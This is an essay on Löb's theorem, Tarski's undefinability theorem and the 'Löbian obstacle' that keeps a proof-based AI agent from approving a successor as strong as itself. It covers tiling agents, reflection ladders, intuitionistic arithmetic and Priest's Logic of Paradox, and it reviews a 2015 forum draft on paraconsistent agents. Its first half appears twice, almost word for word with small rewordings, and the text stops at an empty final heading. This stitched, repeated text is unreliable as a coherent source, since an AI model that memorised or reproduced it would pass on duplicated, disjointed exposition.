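# What weakening classical logic costs an agent that must reason about itself

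## What a consistent reasoner cannot prove about itself

Classical logic is the logic of ordinary mathematics. Every sentence in it is either true or false, but not both, and a contradiction implies every sentence, a rule logicians call explosion. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel and Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent classical theory containing elementary arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences or prove its own consistency. In 1955 Martin Löb proved that such a theory can prove "if S has a proof, then S holds" only when it can already prove the sentence S.

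The theorems are about mathematics, but they also apply to any agent that acts on proofs. Such an agent has to judge its own reasoning whenever it leaves a decision to its later self or to a machine it has built with the same design, and the theorems limit its ability to do this. Logicians, philosophers and, more recently, AI safety researchers have proposed ways around this limit, all of which have drawbacks. Some proposals change the logic so that a sentence may be both true and false, or neither. Others keep classical logic and have the agent claim less about itself.

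### Arithmetic that describes its own proofs

The usual model of a formal reasoner is Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. ("First-order" means that its variables range over numbers, not sets of numbers.) A few axioms fix how zero, "add one", addition and multiplication behave. The remaining axioms come from an induction scheme, under which every number has a property if 0 has it and n + 1 has it whenever n does. The scheme supplies one axiom for each property the language can express, so there are infinitely many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out that a routine mechanical procedure can still check whether a given sentence is one of them.

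PA's formulas are about numbers, so Gödel coded sentences and proofs as numbers. If the symbol "0" has the number 1 and the symbol "=" has the number 3, the sentence "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 3, 1, which is coded as the single number 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270. The sequence can be recovered because 270 splits into primes in only one way. A proof is a sequence of sentences, so it gets a number too. Checking a proof is mechanical, and arithmetic can express any mechanical check on numbers, so some arithmetical formula holds of p and x exactly when p codes a proof in PA of the sentence with code x. Adding "there is a p such that" to the front of this formula gives the provability predicate. For a sentence A, □A stands for the arithmetical sentence that A has a proof in PA.

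Löb isolated three facts about the box, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* writes out:

- Necessitation: if PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- Distribution: PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- Internal necessitation: PA proves □A → □□A.

Necessitation holds because any proof of A in PA has a number, and PA can check that this number encodes a proof of A. Distribution holds because a proof of A → B and a proof of A can be combined, using modus ponens, into a proof of B. Internal necessitation holds because PA can formalize the argument for necessitation. Necessitation applies only to theorems, and PA does not prove A → □A in general.

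The last ingredient is self-reference. For any property F that arithmetic can express, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence D such that PA proves D ↔ F(D), where F(D) is short for "the code of D has F". The construction uses an operation that takes the code of a formula with one gap, fills the gap with that code, and returns the code of the resulting sentence. This operation is mechanical, so arithmetic can express it. Let E(x) be the formula "the operation, applied to x, yields a number with property F", let e be the code of E(x), and let D be E(e). Applied to e, the operation yields the code of D, so D holds exactly when the code of D has F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the lemma guarantees only that the two sides have the same truth value, although people often describe D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has F.

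### Truth, consistency and Löb's theorem

Suppose arithmetic had a formula True(x) for which PA proved the T-schema, True(S) ↔ S for every sentence S. Applying the diagonal lemma to ¬True(x) gives a liar sentence L with L ↔ ¬True(L). The T-schema gives True(L) ↔ L, so True(L) is equivalent to its own negation, a contradiction. Therefore, if PA is consistent, no such formula exists. This is Tarski's undefinability theorem. A richer language can define truth for arithmetic, but not for itself.

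The formula still leads to a contradiction without excluded middle, the law that every sentence or its negation holds. Assuming True(L) gives ¬True(L), which contradicts the assumption, so ¬True(L) holds without it. True(L) then follows from ¬True(L). Intuitionistic logic, the best-known logic without excluded middle, allows each of these steps.

PA cannot define truth, so no single sentence of PA expresses "everything PA proves is true". The soundness schema expresses the claim one sentence at a time, with an instance □A → A for every sentence A. Every instance is true of the natural numbers. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □A → A if and only if PA proves A.

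Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows at once. Let A be ⊥, some plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. Then □⊥ → ⊥ amounts to "PA does not prove 0 = 1", which is to say that PA is consistent. If PA proved that, it would prove 0 = 1. (Löb was in fact answering a question of Leon Henkin's from 1952, about sentences equivalent to their own provability. The theorem makes all of them provable. Löb credited its general form to an anonymous referee, who was Henkin.)

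One direction of Löb's theorem is trivial, since a theory that proves A also proves that any statement implies A. For the other direction, suppose PA proves □A → A. In the table, modus ponens is the rule that Y follows from X and X → Y.

| Line | PA proves | By |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → A) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | L → (□L → A) | one half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → A)) | necessitation, from 2 |
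| 4 | □L → □(□L → A) | distribution and modus ponens, from 3 |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □A) | distribution, chained to 4 |
| 6 | □L → □□L | internal necessitation |
| 7 | □L → □A | lines 5 and 6, using the premise □L twice |
| 8 | □A → A | the supposition |
| 9 | □L → A | chaining 7 and 8 |
| 10 | L | line 9 and the other half of line 1, by modus ponens |
| 11 | □L | necessitation, from 10 |
| 12 | A | modus ponens, from 9 and 11 |

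Apart from the facts about provability and the diagonal lemma, the proof takes one half of an equivalence, chains conditionals, applies modus ponens and uses one premise twice. No negation sign occurs anywhere. Excluded middle therefore does no work, and neither does explosion. (With truth in place of provability, much the same lines produce Curry's paradox, which is a problem for logics that tolerate contradictions.)

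An agent gains nothing here by reasoning intuitionistically. The intuitionistic counterpart of PA is Heyting arithmetic (HA), and adding excluded middle to HA gives PA (Frittaion, 2024, *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic*). The diagonal lemma needs only a theory that can compute mechanical functions, which HA can, and *An Escape from Vardanyan's Theorem* (2021) records the three facts about the box for theories that extend HA, so all twelve lines of the proof hold in HA. *On the Provability Logic of HA* (2022), which completely describes what HA can prove about its own provability, also starts from the intuitionistic version of Löb's principle and adds further principles to it. Frittaion does remark in passing that Löb's theorem "does not hold wholesale" for HA, but if that means the theorem in the form above, the table refutes it.

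Another possible way out is to redefine provability, as J. Barkley Rosser did in 1936. A sentence is Rosser-provable if it has a proof and no refutation with a smaller code. In a consistent theory, the Rosser-provable sentences are the same as the provable ones, but PA proves that 0 = 1 is not Rosser-provable. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, derive this fact in the proof checker Lean, along with Gödel's two theorems and Löb's.

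If B is Rosser's provability predicate, PA can prove a "consistency" statement written with B, but it still cannot prove the soundness schema B(φ) → φ, which an agent needs in order to rely on a proof it has not seen. Let G be a sentence equivalent to ¬B(G). If PA proved B(G) → G, it would prove that B(G) implies ¬B(G), hence ¬B(G), hence G. Necessitation would then yield B(G), and PA would be inconsistent. The same argument rules out the schema for any predicate that obeys necessitation.

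The same limit applies to an agent's own mathematical beliefs, as Schwarz argues in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*. The theory in this case is the deductive closure of those beliefs, meaning the beliefs plus everything PA can deduce from them. If some program could list the beliefs, and they are consistent with PA, then "deducible from what I believe" obeys Löb's three conditions, and the closure cannot contain the arithmetical statement of its own consistency. Schwarz at first concluded, more strongly, that nobody can consistently believe their mathematical beliefs to be consistent. A reader replied that someone whose only mathematical belief is 0 = 0 can believe this in ordinary words without believing the arithmetical sentence that codes it, and Schwarz conceded the gap. The result about the closure still holds, and it is the relevant result for an agent prepared to act on anything it can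 deduce.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

The agent comes from *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, in which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) set out to model a machine that improves itself by building successors. They called such agents "tiling" because each approves another with much the same design and goals, and the pattern repeats.

The agent has a goal and a theory T, which we can take to be PA. Call an action good if it either achieves the goal or changes nothing that matters. The agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action is good. Suppose one available action is to build a successor with the same goal, theory and rule, but perhaps a faster processor. The agent may build the successor only after proving in T that everything the successor does will be good.

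The parent knows the successor's design, so it can prove that for every action a, if the successor takes a, then □Good(a). It needs to prove that for every a, if the successor takes a, then Good(a). The missing step is □Good(a) → Good(a) for all a, which is the soundness schema applied to claims about actions. If T proved that general statement, it would prove it for each particular action, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove Good(a) for every action, including "drain the coolant from the reactor".

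This is the Löbian obstacle. The parent can still prove Good(a) directly for a particular action a, which might be enough if there are only three possible actions. But people usually build a cleverer successor because nobody can work out its moves beforehand, so the parent can only approve them in general terms.

A natural patch makes matters worse. Suppose the agent counts an action as acceptable if it is good or if T proves that it is acceptable. This relies on the mistaken idea that a chain of such proofs must end in real goodness. T can prove from the definition that □Acceptable(a) implies Acceptable(a), so by Löb's theorem T proves Acceptable(a) for every action a, good or not, and the agent will now do anything.

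A better idea is to let the parent use a stronger theory than the child. Let T₁ be T plus the soundness schema for T, in the version that covers "for every a" statements, let T₂ be T₁ plus the soundness schema for T₁, and so on. An agent using T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. After five generations the line reaches T, where the agent can approve nothing as strong as itself. Starting higher only delays this. The union of all the finite stages, T_ω, contains the soundness schema for each Tₙ, but the successor has to use some particular Tₙ, and only n generations remain before the line reaches T. Logicians extend the sequence much further using the infinite ordinals, but every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the line still reaches T after finitely many generations.

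The lower theories are weaker, as Goodstein's theorem shows. It states that every sequence of whole numbers of a certain kind eventually reaches 0. PA can prove this for any particular starting number, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove it for all of them. If T is PA, T₁ proves the general theorem, because PA proves that it has a proof for each starting number, and the soundness schema lets T₁ infer that the theorem holds for each one. A descendant that had stepped down to PA would be unable to prove a theorem that its ancestor could prove.

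An intuitionistic agent faces the same obstacle as a classical one, and its ladder reaches fewer truths. Solomon Feferman proved that every true sentence of arithmetic is provable on some rung over PA, if the ladder extends far enough into the infinite. This fails over HA. Frittaion's counterexample is Markov's principle, which allows the step from "it is impossible that this search never succeeds" to "it succeeds". The principle is true, but no rung over HA proves it in general form.

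The essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* disputes that there is an obstacle. It argues that a logic should not be expected to prove its own soundness, because whether an agent's conclusions are true depends on how its symbols map onto the world, and no formal system contains that mapping. People trust their own reasoning without a proof that it is sound. On this view, an agent likewise believes, outside its logic, that its logic is sound, and this belief extends to proofs from any other agent that uses the same logic.

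A commenter replies that the extra belief either leaves the agent's decisions unchanged, in which case the agent is still stuck, or changes them, in which case the belief works like an axiom. With that axiom, the agent can justify trusting its old logic but not the enlarged system, so it has moved up only one level and still cannot approve a successor that holds the same extra belief. The reply seems logically right to me, though the essay has a point that people's trust in their own reasoning comes in degrees and can change with experience.

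## What a consistent reasoner cannot prove about itself

In classical logic, the logic of ordinary mathematics, every sentence is either true or false, never both, and a contradiction implies every sentence, a rule called explosion. In the 1930s, Kurt Gödel and Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent classical theory containing elementary arithmetic can neither define truth for its own sentences nor prove its own consistency. In 1955, Martin Löb proved that such a theory can prove "if S has a proof in this theory, then S holds" only for sentences S that it can already prove.

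The theorems concern mathematics, but they apply to any agent that acts on proofs. Such an agent has to judge its own reasoning whenever it leaves a decision to its later self, or to a machine it has built to the same design, and the theorems limit what it can prove about that reasoning. Logicians, philosophers and, more recently, AI safety researchers have proposed ways around these limits, all of which have drawbacks. Some proposals change the logic so that a sentence may be both true and false, or neither. Others keep classical logic and have the agent claim less about itself.

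### Arithmetic that describes its own proofs

The usual model of a formal reasoner is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. "First-order" means that its variables range over numbers, not sets of numbers. A few axioms describe how zero, "add one", addition and multiplication behave. An induction scheme adds that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. The scheme supplies infinitely many axioms, one for each property the language can express, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out, checking whether a given sentence is one of them is a routine mechanical task.

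The language of PA describes only numbers, so Gödel assigned numbers to sentences and proofs. If the symbol "0" has the number 1 and the symbol "=" has the number 3, the sentence "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 3, 1. The single number 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270 encodes this sequence, which can be recovered because 270 has only one prime factorization. A proof is a sequence of sentences, so it can be numbered too. Checking a proof is mechanical, and arithmetic can express any mechanical check on numbers. There is therefore an arithmetical formula that holds of p and x exactly when p codes a proof in PA of the sentence with code x. Adding "there is a p such that" to the front of this formula gives the provability predicate. For a sentence A, □A stands for the arithmetical sentence that A has a proof in PA.

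Löb isolated three facts about the box, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* writes out:

- Necessitation: if PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- Distribution: PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- Internal necessitation: PA proves □A → □□A.

Necessitation holds because every actual proof is coded by a specific number, which PA can check. Distribution holds because a proof of A → B and a proof of A can be combined into a proof of B. Internal necessitation holds because PA can carry out the argument for necessitation. Necessitation is a rule about theorems, so it does not imply that PA proves the sentence A → □A, which in general it does not.

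The last ingredient is self-reference. For any property F that arithmetic can express, the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence D such that PA proves D ↔ F(D), where F(D) is short for "the code of D has F". To construct D, take the operation that receives the code of a formula with one gap, fills the gap with that code, and returns the code of the resulting sentence. The operation is mechanical, so arithmetic can express it. Let E(x) be the formula "the operation, applied to x, yields a number with property F", let e be the code of E(x), and let D be E(e). Applied to e, the operation yields the code of D, so D holds exactly when the code of D has F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the lemma guarantees only that D and F(D) have the same truth value, although people often describe D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has F.

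### Truth, consistency and Löb's theorem

Suppose arithmetic had a formula True(x) satisfying the T-schema, meaning that PA proved True(S) ↔ S for every sentence S. The diagonal lemma, applied to ¬True(x), gives a liar sentence L for which PA proves L ↔ ¬True(L). The T-schema gives True(L) ↔ L, so PA would prove True(L) ↔ ¬True(L), which is a contradiction. Therefore, if PA is consistent, no such formula exists. This is Tarski's undefinability theorem. A richer language can define truth for arithmetic, but it cannot define truth for itself.

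Dropping excluded middle, the law that either a sentence or its negation holds, does not stop the formula True from producing a contradiction. Assuming True(L) leads to ¬True(L), so ¬True(L) holds without the assumption, and True(L) then follows from it. Intuitionistic logic, the best-known logic without excluded middle, allows each of these steps.

PA cannot define truth, so it has no single sentence for "everything PA proves is true". It can still express the claim one sentence at a time through the soundness schema, □A → A for every sentence A. Every instance is true of the natural numbers, but by Löb's theorem, PA proves □A → A if and only if PA proves A.

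Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows at once. Let A be ⊥, some plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. Then □⊥ → ⊥ amounts to "PA does not prove 0 = 1", which is to say that PA is consistent. If PA proved that, it would prove 0 = 1. (Löb was in fact answering a question of Leon Henkin's from 1952, about sentences equivalent to their own provability. The theorem makes all of them provable. Löb credited its general form to an anonymous referee, who was Henkin.)

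One direction of Löb's theorem is trivial, since a theory that proves A also proves that any sentence implies A. To prove the other direction, suppose PA proves □A → A. In the table, modus ponens is the rule that derives Y from X and X → Y, and L is a new sentence, not the liar.

| Line | PA proves | By |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → A) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | L → (□L → A) | one half of line 1 |
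| 3 | □(L → (□L → A)) | necessitation, from 2 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → A) | distribution and modus ponens, from 3 |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □A) | distribution, chained to 4 |
| 6 | □L → □□L | internal necessitation |
| 7 | □L → □A | lines 5 and 6, using the premise □L twice |
| 8 | □A → A | the supposition |
| 9 | □L → A | chaining 7 and 8 |
| 10 | L | line 9 and the other half of line 1, by modus ponens |
| 11 | □L | necessitation, from 10 |
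| 12 | A | modus ponens, from 9 and 11 |

Apart from the diagonal lemma and the facts about provability, the proof takes one half of an equivalence, chains conditionals, applies modus ponens and uses one premise twice. No negation sign occurs anywhere. Excluded middle therefore does no work, and neither does explosion. (With truth in place of provability, much the same lines produce Curry's paradox, which troubles logics that tolerate contradictions.)

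So an agent gains nothing here by reasoning intuitionistically. Frittaion (2024), in *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic*, explains that the intuitionistic counterpart of PA is Heyting arithmetic (HA), and that PA is HA plus excluded middle. The diagonal lemma needs only a theory that can compute mechanical functions, which HA can. *An Escape from Vardanyan's Theorem* (2021) records the three facts about the box for theories that extend HA, so all twelve lines hold in HA. *On the Provability Logic of HA* (2022) also supports this conclusion. Its complete description of what HA can prove about its own provability starts from the intuitionistic version of Löb's principle and adds further principles. Frittaion does remark in passing that Löb's theorem "does not hold wholesale" for HA. If that means the theorem in the form above, the table shows that the remark is false.

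One could also try to avoid this limit by redefining provability, as J. Barkley Rosser did in 1936. A sentence is Rosser-provable if it has a proof and no proof with a smaller code refutes it. If a theory is consistent, its Rosser-provable sentences are exactly its provable ones, yet PA proves that 0 = 1 is not Rosser-provable. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) prove this last result in the proof checker Lean, along with Gödel's two incompleteness theorems and Löb's theorem.

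PA can prove the consistency statement built from Rosser's provability predicate, but if PA is consistent, it cannot prove every instance of the soundness schema B(φ) → φ for that predicate. An agent needs this schema to rely on a proof it has not seen. The same limit applies to any predicate B that obeys necessitation, meaning that whenever PA proves φ, it also proves B(φ). Let G be a sentence equivalent to ¬B(G). If PA proved B(G) → G, it would prove that B(G) implies ¬B(G), hence ¬B(G), hence G. Necessitation would then yield B(G), and PA would be inconsistent.

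PA itself is not essential either. In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, Schwarz applies Löb's theorem to the set containing all the mathematical sentences an agent believes and everything PA can deduce from them. If some program could list the beliefs, and they are consistent with PA, then "deducible from what I believe" satisfies Löb's three conditions, and the enlarged set cannot contain the arithmetical statement of its own consistency. Schwarz at first drew a stronger conclusion, that nobody can consistently believe their mathematical beliefs to be consistent. A reader replied that someone whose only mathematical belief is 0 = 0 can believe this belief to be consistent, in ordinary words, without believing the arithmetical sentence that codes the claim, and Schwarz conceded the gap. The result about the enlarged set still holds, and that set is the relevant one for an agent prepared to act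 on anything it can deduce.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

The agent discussed here comes from *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, in which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) wanted to model a machine that modifies itself by building successors. They called such agents "tiling" because each approves another much like itself, including in its goals, and the pattern repeats.

The agent has a goal and a theory T, which we can take to be PA. An action is good if it either achieves the goal or changes nothing that matters. The agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action is good. One available action is to build a successor with the same goal, theory and rule, but perhaps a faster processor. The parent may build the successor only if it can prove that whatever the successor does will be good.

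The parent can inspect the successor's design, so it can prove that for every action a, if the successor takes a, then □Good(a). But it needs to prove that for every a, if the successor takes a, then Good(a). The missing step is □Good(a) → Good(a) for all a, which is the soundness schema applied to claims about actions. If T proved this general statement, it would prove each instance, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove Good(a) for every action, including draining the coolant from a reactor.

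This is the Löbian obstacle. The parent may still be able to prove Good(a) directly for a particular action a, which might be enough when there are only three possible actions. But the usual reason for building a cleverer successor is that nobody can work out its actions beforehand, so the parent can only approve them in general terms.

A natural patch makes matters worse. Under this patch, the agent counts an action as acceptable if it is good or if T proves that it is acceptable. A chain of such proofs need not end in real goodness, though the patch assumes it must. By definition, □Acceptable(a) implies Acceptable(a). T can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem T proves Acceptable(a) for every action a, and the agent will now do anything.

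A better idea is to make the parent's theory stronger than the child's. Write T₁ for T plus the soundness schema for T, in the version that covers "for every a" statements, T₂ for T₁ plus the soundness schema for T₁, and so on. An agent using T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. After five generations the successor uses T and can approve nothing as strong as itself. An agent could instead start with the union of all the finite stages, which contains the soundness schema for each Tₙ, but its successor would have to use some particular Tₙ, leaving only n further generations before T. Logicians extend the sequence of theories much further using the infinite ordinals, but every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so these chains of successors also end.

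The lower rungs are weaker. According to Goodstein's theorem, certain sequences of whole numbers all eventually reach 0. PA can prove this for any particular starting number, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it cannot prove it for all of them at once. If T is PA, T₁ can prove the general theorem, because PA proves that it has a proof for each starting number, and the soundness schema lets T₁ infer that the theorem holds for all of them. A descendant that stepped down from T₁ to PA could no longer prove the general theorem.

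An intuitionistic agent faces the same obstacle as a classical one, and it can prove fewer truths by climbing the same ladder. Solomon Feferman proved that every true sentence of arithmetic appears on some rung over PA, if the ladder extends far enough into the infinite. This fails over HA. Frittaion's counterexample is Markov's principle, which allows the step from "it is impossible that this search never succeeds" to "it succeeds". The principle is true, but no rung over HA proves it in general form.

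*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that there is no obstacle, because a logic should not be expected to prove its own soundness. Whether an agent's conclusions are true depends on how its symbols map onto the world, and no formal system contains that mapping. People trust their own reasoning without a proof that it is sound. On this view, an agent believes, outside its logic, that the logic is sound, and this belief extends to proofs from any other agent that uses the same logic.

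A commenter asked what the extra belief does. If it doesn't change the agent's decisions, the agent is still stuck. If it does, it works like an axiom and moves the agent one rung up the ladder, to a larger system that justifies trust in the old logic but not in itself. The agent then cannot approve a successor that holds the same extra belief. The commenter's logic is stronger, but the essay has a point about certainty, since people trust their own reasoning to a degree and can revise that trust with experience. Research has also moved in that direction. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found only partial remedies for agents that require proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) instead considers agents that maximise expected utility and sketches some basic tiling results for them.

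### Three costs

An agent that escapes the obstacle can lose inferences it could make before. The loss of Markov's principle is a small example. In the worst case, the agent can still trust itself but can no longer do the ordinary reasoning it wanted to trust.

It can also leave the agent exploitable, meaning that a strategy exists for taking value from it without matching risk. The standard example is a Dutch book. Suppose an agent treats its probability for a sentence as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and it assigns 0.6 to both S and not-S. A bookmaker sells it both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent loses 20 cents whether or not S is true. If the agent assigned 0.4 to each, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from it for 80 cents and collect $1. The agent avoids both losses only if the two prices add up to $1. A probability assignment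 is coherent if it respects this constraint and the other classical relations among sentences.

The claim that "exactly one of them pays" assumes classical logic. If S could be both true and false, and both tickets paid, the agent would come out 80 cents ahead. If S were neither and no ticket paid, it would lose the whole $1.20. So we can't tell whether a non-classical agent is exploitable until we specify how its bets settle.

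The third cost is computability. A program can list the theorems of PA, but no program can decide for every sentence whether it will appear on the list. The question is still limit computable, because a program can guess "no" and switch permanently to "yes" if it finds a proof. Its guesses always settle on the right answer, but nothing in the procedure shows whether a "no" is final. Some escapes need only an ordinary program, some need a limit of this kind, and some need more. The costs also interact. No program can compute a coherent assignment that gives every theorem of PA probability 1, so an agent that runs on a real computer will offer some bad prices, which matter only if a bettor it is likely to meet can find them.

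The agent of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff does rather well by these measures, though it cannot hand over to an agent whose theory is as strong as its own. It has all of PA, it never bets on a falsehood if its theory is sound, and an ordinary program can run it, provided it gives up on searches that take too long.

Only two families of proposal change the logic. Paraconsistent logics drop explosion, the rule that a contradiction implies every sentence, so the liar sentence can be both true and false without making everything else true. Paracomplete logics let it be neither. They drop excluded middle, but they also have to restrict some other rule, because intuitionistic logic drops excluded middle too and still runs into Tarski's contradiction. The remaining proposals keep every classical law and weaken something else. With a probabilistic truth predicate, the agent assigns probabilities to sentences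 about its own probabilities, but its information about them is very slightly inexact. Logical induction produces computable beliefs that become reliable only in the long run. Reflective oracles answer questions about programs that consult the oracle, and they answer at random when any fixed answer would make itself wrong. Bounded proof search limits the length of the proofs the agent considers, and case-by-case proof replaces the general claim of soundness with a program that proves each instance as it comes up.

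## Logics that tolerate contradictions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) gives a practical reason to use a paraconsistent logic, one without explosion. Large databases often contain inconsistent entries because of typing mistakes or conflicting sources, and no general procedure finds them all. A program that reasons classically from inconsistent entries can derive any answer to any query. Using a paraconsistent logic here doesn't commit anyone to dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true, for which the liar sentence is the usual example.

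An agent that has to trust its successor might want a paraconsistent logic for a different reason. A theory that the liar paradox doesn't make trivial can contain its own truth predicate, and perhaps also the soundness schema. But the proof of Löb's theorem never uses explosion, so a paraconsistent agent avoids the theorem only if its logic also blocks some step that the proof does use.

### The Logic of Paradox

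Graham Priest presented the Logic of Paradox (LP) in 1979, building on a three-valued approach from Florencio Asenjo's doctoral work in the 1950s. Each sentence has the value t (true only), f (false only) or b (both true and false). The material conditional A ⊃ B is short for ¬A ∨ B.

| A | B | ¬A | A ∧ B | A ∨ B | A ⊃ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | f | t | t | t |
| t | b | f | b | t | b |
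| t | f | f | f | t | f |
| b | t | b | b | t | t |
| b | b | b | b | b | b |
| b | f | b | f | b | b |
| f | t | t | f | t | t |
| f | b | t | f | b | t |
| f | f | t | f | f | t |

The rows without b are the classical truth table. A sentence holds if its value is t or b, that is, if it is at least true. An argument is valid if its conclusion holds whenever all its premises hold.

The T-schema requires "S is true" to match S, so the two are given the same value. The liar sentence L has the opposite value to "L is true", so its value must be its own opposite, and only b (both true and false) is. L and ¬L then both hold, and so does the biconditional between L and "L is true", since b ⊃ b is b. Saul Kripke devised a construction for sentences that are neither true nor false. If its third value is read as "both" instead, the construction extends this assignment to all of arithmetic with a truth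 predicate. Purely arithmetical sentences keep their classical values, so 0 = 1 is still false and not also true.

Explosion fails in the row where A is b and B is f. There A and ¬A both hold, but B does not.

LP keeps every classical tautology. The table shows that changing an input from b to t or f never changes an output that was already t or f. So if a formula is f on some LP valuation, replacing every b in that valuation with t gives a classical valuation on which the formula is still f, which means it is not a classical tautology.

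The losses are rules of inference, including disjunctive syllogism, the step from "A or B" and "not A" to B. Suppose A is the liar sentence, B is "the reactor is safe", and the reactor is not safe. Then A is both true and false (b), and B is only false (f). Both premises hold because A is b, but the conclusion does not. Modus ponens for ⊃ fails on the same valuation, because A ⊃ B means "not A, or B".

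Chaining conditionals fails as well. If A is t, B is b and C is f, then A ⊃ B and B ⊃ C both hold, but A ⊃ C is false only. This blocks the argument a parent needs to approve its successor. A parent that reasons in LP can know that its successor takes only actions it has proved good, accept the soundness schema, and still be unable to conclude that those actions are good. The failures of chaining and modus ponens also block the proof of Löb's theorem, which uses both throughout.

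### Curry's paradox

We could give the agent a stronger conditional, written →, that does support modus ponens. Curry's paradox, which Haskell Curry published in 1942, limits the properties this conditional can have.

Take any sentence A. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence C that is equivalent to "if C is true, then A". Suppose the theory also lets us exchange "C is true" for C anywhere. Then C is interchangeable with C → A, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry’s Paradox* (2017) derives A as follows:

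| Line | Sentence | By |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C → C | identity |
| 2 | C → (C → A) | exchanging the second C for C → A |
| 3 | C → A | contraction |
| 4 | C | exchanging C → A for C |
| 5 | A | modus ponens, from 3 and 4 |

Suppose a theory contains a sentence C that is equivalent to C → A, where A is any sentence. Then C → (C → A) holds. Contraction, the rule that turns X → (X → Y) into X → Y, lets a premise used twice count as one, so it gives C → A. This is equivalent to C, so C also holds, and A follows by modus ponens. Since A could be any sentence, the theory is trivial, meaning that it proves everything. This derivation, known as Curry's paradox, doesn't use negation, so tolerating contradictions doesn't block it.

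LP's conditional obeys contraction but blocks the derivation at line 5, which needs modus ponens. A conditional that does support modus ponens must block the derivation at line 3 instead. It must also block other derivations, including one that replaces contraction with the law that "X, and if X then Y" implies Y.

### A draft on agents that approve successors

*Paraconsistent Tiling Agents (Very Early Draft)*, posted in 2015 under the handle IAFF User 4 on an online forum about the mathematics of AI agents, describes an agent that reasons in PA*, a version of arithmetic based on LP. The agent takes an action a when it can prove a → G, where G is the statement that the agent achieves its goal. According to the draft, PA* proves the soundness schema for its own proofs (called a T-schema in the draft), so a parent can rely on whatever its successor proves.

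One commenter asked which conditionals would work and which step of Löb's theorem fails. IAFF User 4 replied that contraction would lead to Curry's paradox, but thought the conditional of RM3, a three-valued logic, should be suitable. However, RM3 supports both modus ponens and contraction, so a theory that combined it with the T-schema would be trivial. To see why, take a Curry sentence C that is equivalent to C → (0 = 1), where 0 = 1 has the value f. In RM3, this conditional is f if C is t or b, and t if C is f, so C can't have the same value as the conditional.

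The reply offered two guesses about Löb's theorem, one that a law like modus ponens fails and the other that the self-referential sentence in the proof might not exist in a paraconsistent setting. The first is nearly right, since LP's conditional keeps modus ponens as a law but not as a rule of inference. The second is unlikely, because the diagonal lemma constructs the sentence by calculating with codes, which doesn't depend on explosion.

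Another commenter asked when a proof that an action achieves the goal guarantees that it does. For comparison, the commenter defined a theory called BAD as PA plus the statement that BAD is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem BAD is inconsistent, so it proves that every action succeeds, and an agent using it will approve its successor. The commenter also cited a known paradox in which an agent proves that a button will get pressed but nobody ever presses it. The commenter wanted some class of sentences on which PA* does better than BAD, but the thread contains no answer.

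The draft's author also considered the case where the agent proves both that an action achieves the goal and that it does not. One tentative solution describes what the agent could do "upon realizing the contradiction". A third commenter pointed out that the agent as defined does not look for contradictions. It searches for a proof of a → G and acts when it finds one.

The commenter then wrote down a stricter rule, that the agent acts only if it can prove (a → G) ∧ ¬(a → ¬G), but suspected that it is "pretty hard to say 'consistently' in a paraconsistent logic". IAFF User 4 was more hopeful, arguing that the rule requires G to be true and not also false, and that paraconsistent agents should adopt it because otherwise they will take actions that they can prove will fail.

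With LP's own conditional, the rule lets the agent act even when the goal is both achieved and not achieved. Suppose the agent takes the action, so a is t, and suppose G is b. Then, by the truth table, a ⊃ G, a ⊃ ¬G and ¬(a ⊃ ¬G) are all b. The whole condition is therefore b, which means that it holds, so the agent acts. The rule also requires the agent to prove that it will take the action before it may take it, because ¬(a ⊃ ¬G) is equivalent to a ∧ G.

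Rewriting the condition with the same connectives can't help. A condition that is f when G is b stays f when G changes to t, because changing an input from b to t never changes an output that is already f. So any condition that lets the agent act when success is certain also lets it act when success is contradictory.

We could instead enrich the language. Newton da Costa and his successors in Brazil developed logics with a consistency operator, written ∘A, which restores explosion for A. In a three-valued version, ∘A is t when A is t or f, and f when A is b. The agent could then insist on G ∧ ∘G, which does exclude b. But if the language also has a truth predicate, we can use the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence M that says "M does not have the value t". If M is t, it should be f, and if M is b or f, it should be t. No value works, so M is a version of the liar paradox that LP cannot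 accommodate. The commenter's suspicion was right, at least for an agent that wants a truth predicate covering its whole language.

### Arithmetic in a relevant logic

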